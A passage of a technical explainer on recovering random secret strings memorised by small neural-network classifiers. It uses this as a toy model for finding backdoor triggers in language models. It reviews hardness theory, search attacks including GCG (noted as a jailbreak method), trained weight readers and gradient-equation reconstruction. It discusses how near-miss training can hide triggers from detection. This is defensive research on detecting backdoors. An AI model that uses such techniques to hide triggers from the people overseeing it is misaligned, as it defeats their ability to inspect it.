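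SGD could also imitate an algorithm that memorises its examples and stores them in scrambled form. This is an inference from how the imitation works, because the theorem guarantees only accurate predictions. If it is right, networks "trained by SGD" can include ones that someone designed through their starting weights, so a claim about ordinary training has to specify a standard architecture and random starting weights.

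The batch size matters as well. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent with large batches and a little noise cannot imitate every algorithm. Their main example is parity, the task of learning whether an unknown set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. For a family of functions, the accuracy on new examples is at most

$$\frac12+\frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1m+C\right)^{1/4}$$

Here m is the batch size, σ is the size of the noise, and J is the sum of the gradients training would produce on random labels. C measures how well one function from the family predicts another on average. Knowing one parity doesn't help predict a different one, so C is the chance of picking the same parity twice. For parities of 10 bits out of 64, that is about one in 150 billion. With a large enough batch, the bound stays close to ½, which is no better than guessing. With m = 1 the bound gives no useful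 limit, and SGD with suitable starting weights does learn parities.

Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from random starting weights also fails, even without noise, on any function that random networks predict poorly enough. If they are right, ordinary training can't carry out arbitrary algorithms, so it is less likely to scramble memorised strings the way someone could on purpose. The strings could still be hard to find. These limits apply to learning a rule that predicts new examples, and a network can memorise random strings without learning one. They don't describe how the weights store memorised strings.

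### Hidden structures that seem hard to find on average

NP-hardness is about the worst case, but some problems seem hard even when they are generated at random. For example, suppose a coin flip decides whether each pair of people in a population of n = 1,000,000 know each other, and then 100 people picked at random are all introduced to one another. A group of more than 40 mutual acquaintances almost never arises by chance in a population this large, so an exhaustive search would find the 100. The known efficient methods need a group of roughly √n people, which here is about 1,000.

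This is the planted clique problem. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (2025) notes that for groups much smaller than √n, a growing number of proofs about restricted kinds of algorithm suggest the problem is intractable. In this range the data determine the answer, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

Recovering memorised strings resembles the planted clique problem. The strings are random, training stores them in the weights, and a searcher can check a guess quickly. But nobody appears to have shown that an efficient way to recover strings from trained networks would also solve planted clique. Without such a reduction, planted clique only illustrates by analogy that a randomly hidden structure can be identifiable and still seem hard to find.

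Many lower bounds for such problems apply to low-degree polynomials. In planted clique, a polynomial of degree three can count triangles, sets of three people who all know one another, and an unusually high count may indicate a large group. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey of this approach, lists results for planted clique, hidden communities in networks and many other problems. Its author knows of no higher-degree polynomials that match the known algorithms that take more than polynomial time, so the link between degree and running time is less well tested for slower algorithms. *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (2026) instead proves lower bounds for algorithms with limited memory.

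A lower bound for one class of algorithms doesn't rule out faster algorithms outside that class. Statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, can't learn parities efficiently, but Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, learns them quickly from individual examples that contain no errors.

*Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) studies how computationally hard it is to find two different sets of weights that make a single-layer network give the same labels to all the data. This problem is the reverse of string recovery, because the data are known and the weights are unknown.

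### Recent theorems on reconstructing training data

Some theorems from 2025 and 2026 show that reconstructing training data from a model is impossible with any amount of computation, and others show that it is easy. But the reasons don't apply to random bit strings memorised by a membership classifier.

*On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives a simple example in which recovering the training data is impossible. Fitting a straight line to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), or to (1, 1) and (2, 2), gives f(x) = x, so no amount of computation can determine from the line which pair was used. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for methods that reconstruct a neural network's training data from the mathematical conditions that training satisfies. Without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely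 many other datasets fit those conditions, and some can be arbitrarily far from the real one.

A membership classifier is different because the searcher already knows that every entry of a secret is one of two values and that the network must give the whole string a high score. If the network accepts only its 16 secrets, the only remaining obstacle to finding them is computation.

*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) describes a case where reconstruction is easy. A test for whether a given data point was in the training set can be used to reconstruct training data if there is a short list of candidates to run it on. In the paper's setting, the adversary designs the data distribution and can therefore limit the list to n²/δ candidates, where n is the number of training points and δ sets the tolerated chance of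 failure. For 16 training points and δ = 0.01, that is 25,600 candidates. For uniformly random 64-bit strings, the list would have to contain all of the roughly 18 billion billion possible strings.

Levi and Dagan also give an efficient attack for some exponentially large sets of possible data points. They divide the points into a polynomial number of categories and construct one candidate per category. This proves that, for a class of convex learning problems, any learner that is accurate on every distribution must reveal a constant fraction of its training points on some distribution. But the adversary has to build the categories into the data, and uniformly random strings have no categories that would narrow the search.

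### What a theorem would need

A theorem that memorised strings are hard to recover would have to specify how chance generates the networks. Let S be a set of random n-bit strings, and let r be the seed that determines the starting weights, the other training examples and the order of the batches. Let Trainₙ be the recipe, which fixes the architecture, loss, step size, batch size and number of steps for each string length n. The theorem would then state that, for every algorithm A in some class and all large enough n,

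$$\Pr_{S,\,r}\big[A(\mathrm{Train}_n(S;r))\text{ includes a string from }S\big]\le\delta(n)$$

where δ(n) is small and A can output only a limited number of strings. The theorem would also have to establish that training succeeds, so that the network accepts S and few other strings.

The string length n has to grow, because an exhaustive search takes a fixed number of steps at any single length. The recipe must therefore specify how the width, the depth and the number of secrets grow with n. The answer could depend on these choices, since a very wide network might give each string its own neuron, while in a narrow one the strings have to share neurons. It could also depend on the training examples, including whether they contain hard negatives.

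If the class includes every efficient algorithm, such a theorem would also prove that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to carry out but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Much of cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that any exist. Training is an efficient calculation that turns strings and a seed into weights, and it can end with a check that the network accepts its strings, so that failed runs don't count. Reversing this calculation would give strings that the network accepts, and these would be the secrets, since it accepts almost nothing else. So if recovering the secrets is hard for every efficient algorithm, training with this check is a one-way function.

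An unconditional proof that recovering memorised strings is hard would establish more than P ≠ NP, and a conditional proof would need an assumption at least as strong as the existence of one-way functions. The usual approach would be to convert a problem already believed to be hard into string recovery. For planted clique, the conversion would turn a graph into weights that look as if training had produced them, with memorised strings that reveal the hidden clique. It would have to produce these weights without knowing the clique, whereas training needs the strings as data.

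Restricting the theorem to a smaller class of algorithms, such as low-degree polynomials in the weights, could avoid the need for an assumption. But proofs of this kind rely on a precise description of the random object. In planted clique, an independent coin flip decides whether each pair of vertices is connected, except for pairs within the hidden clique. Thousands of gradient steps make the weights of a trained network depend on one another, and no comparably simple description of their distribution is available.

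## Searching for memorised strings in small trained networks

There is no theorem about trained weights, so the direct test is to train networks on known secrets and then try to recover them. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a test on networks small enough to run on every possible input. Simple searches found most of the secrets when the non-secret strings in the training data were random, but did little or no better than guessing on most of the deeper networks when many of those strings were near-misses of the secrets.

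The experimenters treat the task as a toy version of the problem in *Eliciting bad contexts*. They presume that anyone who could find a language model's triggers could also solve this smaller problem. That isn't certain, because a language model's triggers may be made of words, and a search can exploit regularities in language that random bits don't have.

### Two ways of training the same network

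Each network is an MLP trained as a membership classifier for 16 secret strings. The experimenters used one, two or three hidden layers and four types of layer:

- ReLU, as described earlier.
- ReLU², which squares the output of the ReLU.
- Bilinear, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them.
- SwiGLU, which also multiplies two sums but first passes one of them through a smooth curve that resembles ReLU.

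Every layer begins by rescaling its inputs to a standard overall size, a step called RMSNorm. All the networks have the same number of weights, so the deeper ones have fewer neurons per layer.

In balanced training, half of each batch consists of secrets and the other half of uniformly random strings. A batch of 512 therefore contains each secret 16 times on average.

In hard-negative training, half of the examples are again uniformly random. To make each of the others, the training program picks one of the 16 secrets and flips each of its bits with a small fixed probability. If no bit flips, the string is still a secret and is labelled "member". Otherwise it is a hard negative. With an average of two flips in a 28-bit string, for example, about one in eight of these strings would still be secrets, so secrets would make up about 6% of the training examples instead of half.

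A search could fail because the network never learned its secrets, so the experimenters checked for this by running each network on all possible inputs. They counted the non-secret strings that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring secret. If the count is zero, the 16 highest-scoring strings are exactly the 16 secrets.

The post's introduction mentions strings of 34 bits or more, but the post limits its search to a fraction of the compute needed for 2²⁸ runs, so these networks apparently took 28-bit inputs. Checking every 28-bit input is quick.

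### The search methods, step by step

Every search could use as much computation as roughly 5.4 million runs of the network, about 2% of what it would take to run the network on all 2²⁸ inputs. The experimenters set this limit at 40 times the computation a trained weight reader uses on one network. They measured how many memorised strings each search recovered and ignored wrong answers, most of which a searcher can discard by score.

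The simplest search is the bit-by-bit hill climbing described earlier, which the post calls iterated conditional modes (ICM). It passes over the bits repeatedly until a whole pass changes nothing, then restarts from a new random string.

A climb can get stuck at a string that is not a secret, because no single flip raises the score. Suppose 00 scores 2, 01 and 10 each score 1, and 11 scores 3. A climb that reaches 00 stops there, although 11 scores higher. The second method escapes such strings by trying two flips at once. A 28-bit string has 378 pairs of bits, so checking every pair takes 13.5 times as many runs as checking each bit alone.

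The third method lets each bit take any real value. It starts from random numbers and follows the gradient, changing all the numbers a little at each step to raise the score. It then rounds by sign, so that positive numbers become one bit value and negative numbers the other, and starts hill climbing with two-bit moves from the result. Rounding is the weak point because the network trained only on whole bits, so it may give a high score to real values that score poorly once rounded.

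Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a search that people often use to find jailbreaks for language models. It uses the gradient to estimate which changes to the input would raise the score most, runs the network on a shortlist of those changes and keeps the best. The shortlist saves a lot of work in a language model, where each position can hold any of many thousands of tokens. GCG has much less of an advantage here, because a 28-bit string allows only 28 single flips and hill climbing can test them all. The common complaint that GCG finds unrealistic text doesn't apply to these networks, because every bit string is a legitimate input.

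The last method starts from the weights. Each neuron in the first layer has one weight per input bit, and a large positive weight suggests that the neuron responds when that bit is 1. The method sets the bits whose weights exceed some cut-off to 1 and the others to 0, and it tries every cut-off because the right one is unknown. For a neuron with weights 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.7, raising the cut-off gives the candidates 1111, 1110, 1010, 1000 and 0000. A neuron with 28 weights gives 29 candidates. For later layers, the method first multiplies the weight matrices together, as if there were no ReLU between them. Hill climbing with two-bit moves then tries to improve each candidate. The experimenters used this method only on ReLU and ReLU² networks.

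They also ran three methods that estimate how often a high score occurs, which do not try to find the strings.

### What the searches recovered

For each type of network, the table shows how many of 16 secrets the best search recovered and how many false positives the exhaustive check produced.

| Layer type | Hidden layers | False positives, balanced | Best recovery, balanced | False positives, hard negatives | Best recovery, hard negatives |
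|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| ReLU | 2 | 0 | 14.5 | 0 | 4.25 |
| ReLU | 3 | 0 | 14.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| ReLU² | 1 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| ReLU² | 2 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| ReLU² | 3 | 5.0 | 14.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 1 | 5.0 | 14.75 | 3.75 | 12.75 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 0 | 14.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bilinear | 3 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 1 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| SwiGLU | 2 | 0 | 13.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
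| SwiGLU | 3 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The networks memorised their secrets almost perfectly under both regimes, so poor memorisation can't explain the low recoveries. Averaged over the four layer types, recovery after balanced training declines gradually with depth, from 15.7 with one hidden layer to 12.6 with three. After training with hard negatives, it drops sharply from 15.2 with one hidden layer to 2.2 with two, then to 0.8 with three.

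Hill climbing with two-bit moves did best, whether it started from random strings or from neurons. GCG and gradient ascent were consistently weaker. After hard-negative training, the searches recovered about four secrets from two-layer ReLU and ReLU² networks, and 0.25 from Bilinear and SwiGLU networks. But the search that starts from neurons was run only on the ReLU and ReLU² networks, and the post doesn't report which search did best on each type of network. The difference may therefore come from the extra method and have little to do with the layers.

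Random sampling with the same budget would find about 0.3 secrets, and the experimenters describe the 0.5 for three-layer ReLU² networks as barely above that. This comparison favours the searches, because the table reports the best of several. Taking the best of five independent random searches for each network, each with this budget, would give an average of about one secret. Five of the eight deeper hard-negative rows fall below that. Hill climbing can do worse than guessing because a failed climb uses its runs on strings that closely resemble one another.

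The ReLU networks are an exception. Their recovery was 2.0 with three layers, about twice the best-of-five figure, and 4.25 with two layers. The post's summary gives recovery on three-layer networks as about zero, which doesn't match its ReLU result.

Every recovery in the table is a multiple of 0.25, so each row probably averages over only four networks. A recovery of 0.25 would then mean that the search found one secret in one network and none in the other three, and differences between 0.25 and 0.5 would not be meaningful.

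### Why near-misses might hide a secret

A random 28-bit string differs from any given secret in about 14 bits, and only about one in 41,000 lies within two bits of any of the 16 secrets. Balanced training therefore rarely includes a near-miss, so the network can fit its data even if its score starts to rise many bits away from a secret.

The single neuron described earlier illustrates this. For a 28-bit string, its bias determines how many wrong bits it tolerates:

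| Wrong bits | Total before the bias | Output with bias −20 | Output with bias −27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 26 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of −20, the neuron responds to only about one random string in 73,000, so balanced training puts little pressure on it to change. Hill climbing finds the secret from any start with at most three wrong bits, because each correction raises the output. But hard negatives constantly penalise the neuron and push its bias towards −27, where its output is the same for a string with one wrong bit as for a string with 14.

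A few bits make a large difference to how many secrets a search can find. Suppose each climb takes 100 runs, so that the budget allows about 54,000 restarts, and suppose that a climb succeeds only if it starts within a certain distance of a secret:

| Largest distance from which a climb succeeds | Average recovery out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 4 bits | 15.9 |
| 3 bits | 8.3 |
| 2 bits | 1.3 |
| 1 bit | 0.1 |

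In this simplified picture, hard negatives would make an easy search hopeless just by removing the slope beyond the first bit or two. In real searches, other secrets and unrelated bumps in the score can also lead the climb away from the target.

The experimenters tested one part of this explanation, that recovery collapses when near-misses are added to the training data of a deeper network. They didn't report how the score changes with distance from a secret, which would be easy to measure by flipping one, two, three or more random bits of each secret and averaging the scores at each distance. If the explanation is right, the score should change gradually with distance after balanced training and spike sharply at distance zero after hard-negative training.

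The regimes also differ in how often secrets appear, which complicates the comparison. Secrets make up half of the examples in balanced training but considerably fewer in hard-negative training, where near-misses replace some of them. A network that sees secrets less often may learn a different kind of score even without near-misses. To separate the two causes, someone could train networks on random negatives only, with secrets as rare as they are in the hard-negative data.

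*Gradient Shaping* (2023), a paper on backdoors, offers some support for the general idea. The usual ways of planting a trigger leave it easy to find with gradients, and making the output change faster near the trigger makes that search less effective.

### Why depth matters

Hard negatives alone did not protect the secrets. Searches still recovered all 16 secrets from one-layer SwiGLU networks and an average of 12.75 from one-layer Bilinear networks, even though the experimenters never tried the neuron-based search on either. The successful searches used only the score and its gradient, so the score must still have led them towards the secrets.

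Algebra may explain this for Bilinear networks. Leaving aside the normalisation, the score of a one-layer Bilinear network is a quadratic function of the input bits, so its average over all strings with d wrong bits is a quadratic function of d. One example is (14 − d)², which is 196 at the secret, 169 with one wrong bit, 100 with four and 0 with 14. A quadratic can't stay flat and then jump at the last bit, so a one-layer network's score has to slope towards its secrets, however many near-misses the network is trained on.

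Each additional layer doubles the highest possible power of d, and higher powers allow sharper spikes. If the average score stays between −1 and 1 at every distance from 1 to 28, the secret's score can be at most about 1.3 with one layer, 2.4 with two and 11 with three. The results fit this account, because only the one-layer Bilinear networks still had false positives after hard-negative training. But the calculation covers only what a network can represent, and nobody has shown that training produces such spikes.

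Inactive ReLUs, which give no gradient, are unlikely to be what makes the strings hard to find. Bilinear layers never switch off in this way, yet the strings were at least as hard to find in the deeper bilinear networks as in the ReLU ones.

Width may also matter. The experimenters kept the number of weights constant, so deeper networks were narrower. A ReLU network with 10,000 weights, for instance, could have about 345 neurons in one hidden layer but only 64 in each of three. With fewer neurons, the secrets might have to share them. Narrowness can't be the whole explanation, since most secrets were recovered from the three-layer networks with balanced training, which were just as narrow. But the experiment doesn't show whether hard-negative searches would fail as often on a wide three-layer network.

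### Whether the training was ordinary

The experimenters conclude that a simple training set-up without deliberately obfuscated computation can implant secrets that are hard to extract. The optimisation was ordinary, since nobody designed the weights and the post specifies Adam for its networks with longer strings. The experimenters didn't compare Adam with plain SGD, which might store the strings differently.

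The data are more open to dispute. The training program needed the secrets to generate the near-misses, and it drew half of all the examples from the neighbourhoods of 16 strings. A dataset not built around random 64-bit secrets would almost never contain a string within two bits of any of them. A sceptic could reasonably say that training on the near-misses hides the secrets nearly as deliberately as setting the weights by hand.

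However, developers also have good reasons to use hard negatives that don't involve hiding anything. A classifier that must accept one password and reject typing errors needs examples of typing errors. Real text also contains near-misses, such as misquotations and successive drafts of a document. The definition of poisoning in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* allows the trainer to choose the input distribution with full knowledge of the trigger rule, as long as the network is judged on the same distribution. The hard-negative networks meet that condition when judged on the mixture they were trained on. The experimenters sampled from one fixed distribution partly so that training would match the inputs a classifier receives in use.

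The repetition is less typical. Over 20,000 batches of 512, balanced training would show a network each secret about 320,000 times, and few passages in a language model's training data appear nearly that often. A string seen ten times may leave a fainter or less sharply bounded trace in the weights, and the experiment doesn't cover that case.

The result therefore seems to apply best to networks that learn to distinguish particular strings from close variants. For random strings without close variants in the data, the same experiment is evidence that recovery is fairly easy, at least at 28 bits.

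### How strong the evidence of hardness is

The title's claim that the behaviours "resist detection" is too broad, because these methods failed at finding a secret, not at recognising one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* notes that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply examples of a trigger, and that such examples are harder to get when triggers are sparse among the inputs.

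The budget also limits what we can conclude from a failed search. For a 28-bit string, 5.4 million runs is about 2^(0.8n), where n is the string's length in bits. A method that needed 2^(0.85n) runs would probably fail this test, but at 64 bits it would be nearly 800 times faster than trying every string. An experiment at one length and one budget can't distinguish such a method from one that learns nothing from the network.

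We don't yet have a measurement of how the computation needed to recover a string grows with its length. Someone could train the same architecture on strings of 16, 20, 24 and 28 bits and record how many runs each search needs to find half of them. If the number of runs doubles with every added bit, the search scales no better than guessing. If it grows more slowly, the search is getting some information about the strings from the network, even if it still fails at 28 bits.

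The post includes some searches at other lengths, but they don't form a curve of recovery against length. Hill climbing from neurons recovered 15.74 of 16 secrets from one-layer networks with 48-bit strings, so one-layer networks stay easy at a length where sampling would be useless. On three-layer networks it recovered 0.09 secrets with 34-bit strings and 1.68 with 64-bit strings. The longer strings were easier to recover, so length alone did not set the difficulty. The 64-bit networks also had 128 neurons per layer instead of 64 and trained for twice as many steps, and either difference could have made their secrets easier to find. The 64-bit result also seems to conflict with the claim that the searches recover about nothing from three-layer networks, since random guessing at that length would find essentially no secrets.

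The methods have a good deal in common, too. Apart from the candidates taken directly from neurons, they all move from one string to a similar one with a higher final score. If hard negatives flatten the score, all of them should fail for the same reason, so five failures count for little more than one. Several quite different attacks are available:

- A search could climb on the totals of hidden neurons. A neuron in the second layer may respond more strongly as a string approaches a secret, even where later layers turn this into a flat score. The candidates from later layers ignored the ReLUs, so they didn't test this.
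- A solver could rule out many strings at once. It would fix the first ten bits, use the weights to calculate an upper limit on the score for every possible ending and discard all 262,144 endings if the limit is too low. This depends on the limits being tight, which tends to become harder with depth.
- A statistical attack could use averages over millions of random strings. If the score is roughly a sum of 16 terms, each of which depends on how many bits match one secret, then the average score will be slightly higher when two input bits agree in the way they agree in most secrets. Combining such averages over pairs and triples of bits might reveal the secrets even if every individual climb gets lost. If the score really is flat away from the secrets, the averages contain nothing either.

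None of these would need large computers at 28 bits, and the experimenters have published their code. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a stronger attack on these networks, so for now the low recoveries mainly show that local search fails on deeper networks trained with near-misses. A method that uses the weights differently could still succeed.

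## Reading memorised strings from the weights

Hill climbing and similar searches use a network's weights mainly to run the network. An attacker can also try to work backwards from the weights to the strings. Researchers have turned single neurons into candidate strings, trained a second network to read the weights, and solved equations that training tends to make the weights satisfy. Solving these equations has recovered dozens of training images from a single network, but nobody appears to have tried it on bit strings. On three-layer membership classifiers on which hill climbing fails, the best attempt so far recovered about three of 16 secrets.

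### Turning neurons into strings

Applying every possible cut-off to a first-layer neuron's weights produces a set of candidate strings. The experimenters who searched the small networks used these candidates as starting points for hill climbing and also counted the secrets among them. With 28-bit strings, the candidates included on average about five of the 16 secrets for one-layer networks and at most 0.5 for deeper ones. With longer strings, the averages were 2.17 for one-layer 48-bit networks, 1.51 for three-layer 64-bit networks and 0.005 for three-layer 34-bit networks (one secret per 200 networks).

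Most of these numbers are low but far above chance. A 64-bit network with 128 neurons in its first layer gives 128 × 65 = 8,320 candidates. The chance that 8,320 random guesses would include a secret is less than one in 100 trillion. So training sometimes stores a secret in a single neuron, much as in the hand-built example.

Neurons that respond to several secrets are harder to read. Suppose a neuron's weights are the sum of several random 64-bit secrets, with each bit written as +1 or −1. The sign of each weight then gives the majority vote of those secrets:

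| Secrets added together | Bits of each secret that the signs get right, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 3 | 48 |
| 16 | 38 |

Random guessing would get 32 of 64 bits right on average. If the score improves as a guess gets closer to a secret, hill climbing can correct the remaining bits. This probably explains why hill climbing raised recovery from 2.17 to 15.74 on the one-layer networks. On the three-layer 64-bit networks, it raised recovery only from 1.51 to 1.68.

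Nearly all the successes came from the first layer. Candidates from the second and third layers included no secrets at 34 or 64 bits. Those layers may still contain usable information that the method missed because it ignores both the ReLUs and the rescaling between layers.

### Training a network to read networks

Instead of choosing a rule for reading weights, the experimenters also trained a weight reader to find one. They generated thousands of membership classifiers with known secrets, gave the reader the weights of each and trained it to output the secrets. They then tested it on networks they had held back. They built a separate reader for each of three kinds of network:

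| String length | Hidden layers | Layer type | Neurons per layer | Example networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 1 | ReLU | 128 | 51,200 |
| 34 bits | 3 | ReLU² | 64 | 19,200 |
| 64 bits | 3 | ReLU² | 128 | 7,680 |

The experimenters apparently trained the three-layer networks with hard negatives. In the 64-bit runs, they gave secrets extra weight in the loss, which would make little sense if secrets already made up half of each batch.

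The reader is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, represents each as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using information from the others. Here each token represents one neuron and contains its incoming weights, its bias and a scaling factor from the normalisation step. A three-layer network with 128 neurons per layer gives 3 × 128 + 1 = 385 tokens, including one for the output neuron. The reader has 16 layers, each of which updates all the tokens once.

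Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what a network computes, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The experimenters therefore trained the reader on reordered and rescaled copies of each network, so that it would not depend on an arbitrary order or scale.

Each token that comes out of the transformer becomes a slot, which gives every bit a probability of being 1. If p_kj is the probability that slot k gives to bit j, and there are K slots, the reader's probability for a string x of zeros and ones is

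$$P(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\prod_{j=1}^{n}p_{kj}^{\,x_j}\,(1-p_{kj})^{1-x_j}$$

Suppose there are two slots and three bits. One slot gives the bits probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 of being 1, so its probability for 101 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The other gives 0.5 for every bit, so its probability is 0.125. The reader's overall probability for 101 is the average, 0.427.

There are many more slots than secrets, so different slots can specialise in different secrets. Training minimises the average of −ln P(s) over the 16 secrets. A perfect reader would give each secret a probability of 1/16, so its loss would be ln 16, or about 2.8. A reader that had learned nothing would have a loss of 44.4 on 64-bit strings and 23.6 on 34-bit strings.

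The slots predict all the bits at once, so the most probable strings are quick to list. The experimenters also hoped that this simple output would help them work out how the reader recovered the strings and turn its method into an explicit algorithm, but they did not succeed.

### What the readers recovered

The table shows how many of the 16 secrets were among each reader's most probable strings, alongside the results for the two methods that start from neurons.

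| Network | Reader, top 16 | Reader, top 1,024 | Neurons alone | Neurons plus hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, one layer | 7.17 | 10.47 | 2.17 | 15.74 |
| 34 bits, three layers | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 64 bits, three layers | 1.82 | 3.28 | 1.51 | 1.68 |

On the 64-bit networks, the reader found slightly more secrets with 16 guesses than were found with thousands of guesses from the neurons. With 1,024 guesses, it found about twice as many as the neuron-based guesses did. The other search methods found essentially none. This is the clearest evidence so far that an efficient method can extract information from these networks' weights that simple searches miss.

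The 48-bit result is less impressive, because hill climbing from neurons recovered almost everything without training on example networks. But the reader did learn more than a neuron-by-neuron rule. In preliminary experiments on one-layer networks, readers identified secrets that differed in many bits from the signs of every neuron. Only readers with several layers did this, and recovery kept improving beyond eight layers, so the reader was probably combining evidence from many neurons over several steps.

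To test whether repeating one step would suffice, the experimenters trained a version of the reader that applied a single transformer layer 16 times. It recovered 5.25 secrets in its top 16 guesses, fewer than the full reader but many more than a reader with one layer. Running it for 32 steps lowered the number to 3.35, so repeating the step doesn't converge on the answer.

The 34-bit reader overfitted, memorising its examples instead of learning a general method. Its top-1,024 recovery rose from about 0.06 to 0.38 on the networks it trained on, but peaked and then fell towards zero on held-back networks. Even so, at its best, the reader's 1,024 guesses found as many secrets on average as 43 million random guesses would.

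Some secrets were much easier to read than others. In the 64-bit networks, the reader's average loss was 8.5 on the easiest secret, or a probability of one in 4,900. On the hardest it was about 40, or one in 2 × 10¹⁷, which is only about 80 times better than guessing. The difference may be because training gives some secrets their own neuron and spreads others over many. Recovering one secret might be enough to show that a network contains something suspicious, but listing them all requires recovering even the hardest.

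Hill climbing could also have started from the reader's guesses, but the experimenters did not report trying this. It might not help much on 64-bit networks, since climbing barely improved the neuron candidates there.

### Why the longer strings were easier to read

The reader did much better on 64-bit networks than on 34-bit ones, although it had fewer than half as many examples to learn from. The networks themselves probably explain the difference, because reading neurons directly, without a trained reader, also found about 300 times as many secrets at 64 bits as at 34 bits.

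The 64-bit networks also had wider layers and trained for twice as long (40,000 steps). The extra width meant each secret could have eight first-layer neurons to itself instead of four. Only these networks were trained with extra weight on the secrets, which could have left clearer traces.

Length itself may also help, though this is only a guess. A neuron whose weights match a 64-bit secret gives a total of 64 for that secret, eight times the size of the total for a random 64-bit string, which is typically about 8 or −8. For 34-bit strings the ratio is only 5.8, so a single neuron separates a secret from random strings less cleanly, and the network may need to combine more neurons. To test this, someone could train networks that differ only in string length, and then vary width, number of steps and class weighting one at a time.

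### What a reader costs

The recovery figures don't include the computation needed to prepare the reader. Training 19,200 networks for 20,000 steps on batches of 512 takes about 200 billion training examples. At three forward passes per example, that is about 590 billion forward passes, enough to run 34 networks on every 34-bit string and find all 544 of their secrets. The reader finds 0.04 secrets per network, so it would have to process over 13,000 networks to find as many. This comparison excludes the computation used to train the reader itself.

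The comparison with random guessing is very different at 64 bits. Generating the example networks took about 470 billion forward passes. The same number of random guesses would find, on average, less than a millionth of a secret, while the reader finds two or three per network. Reading neurons directly is a stronger baseline, since it finds 1.51 secrets with a few thousand forward passes and no preparation.

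Building a reader also requires knowing how the target network was made. Each reader handles a single architecture and string length, and was trained on networks made in the same way as the test networks. Someone who found a network of unknown origin would first have to guess how it was made and then train thousands more in the same way. For a large language model, training even one more would be very expensive.

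### Why trained weights become sums of gradients

The third method needs no example networks. It relies on a relationship between the finished weights and the training data. Let Φ(θ; x) be the score that a network with weights θ gives to input x, and let y be +1 for a member and −1 for a non-member. With the usual loss for two classes, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights as follows:

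$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\sum_i c_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),\qquad c_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)}}$$

The gradient ∇Φ gives how much the score for xᵢ would rise with a small increase in each weight. Every training step adds a weighted sum of these gradients, taken over the training points, to the weights. The coefficient cᵢ shrinks quickly once the network classifies xᵢ confidently, from about 0.12 when yΦ is 2 to about 0.00005 when yΦ is 10. As training goes on, the points closest to the decision boundary account for nearly all the change in the weights.

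The theory applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. For example, doubling every weight in a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases multiplies the output by eight. Once such a network classifies every training point correctly, scaling up all the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing. The starting weights become negligible in comparison, and the ratios between the weights approach fixed values.

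Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, draw on theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky that describe where the weights end up. With infinitely small steps and a fixed dataset, they approach, up to overall scale, a point that satisfies

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

The coefficient λᵢ is zero unless xᵢ is on the margin, meaning that it is among the training points closest to the decision boundary. This is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for finding the smallest weights that classify every point with a margin of at least 1.

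For a network with one hidden layer, the condition has a simple meaning. If v_j is the weight that connects neuron j to the output, the neuron's incoming weights are

$$w_j=v_j\sum_{i:\;\text{neuron } j \text{ is on}}\lambda_i\,y_i\,x_i$$

Each neuron's weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the margin points that activate it. The sum adds members and subtracts non-members, or the reverse if v_j is negative.

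### Recovering images from the equations

Haim and colleagues solve the KKT condition in reverse. They know θ and look for the inputs:

1. Start with at least twice as many random candidate inputs as there could be training points, and label half of them +1 and half −1.
2. Give each candidate a random coefficient λ.
3. Calculate the weighted sum of gradients and measure how far it is from the network's actual weights.
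4. Use gradient descent to adjust the inputs and coefficients so that the distance shrinks, with penalties for negative coefficients and impossible pixel values.

The experiments used two networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and trained on 500 small images. One network separated animals from vehicles, and the other separated odd from even digits. The animal-vehicle network has about 4.1 million weights, and each weight gives one equation. The 500 images and their coefficients contain about 1.5 million unknowns, so the equations could be enough to determine the images.

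For each network, Haim and colleagues show 45 reconstructions that closely resemble training images, with some noise. Good reconstructions came from images on the margin, as the theory predicts. Searching for inputs with extreme scores gave only blurry averages of each class, and at most three or four of the 1,000 first-layer neurons resembled a training image. In a smaller test with 20 points on a circle, solving the equations recovered all 20, while searching for extreme scores recovered seven. So the weights can reveal training data that does not show up in the outputs or in single neurons.

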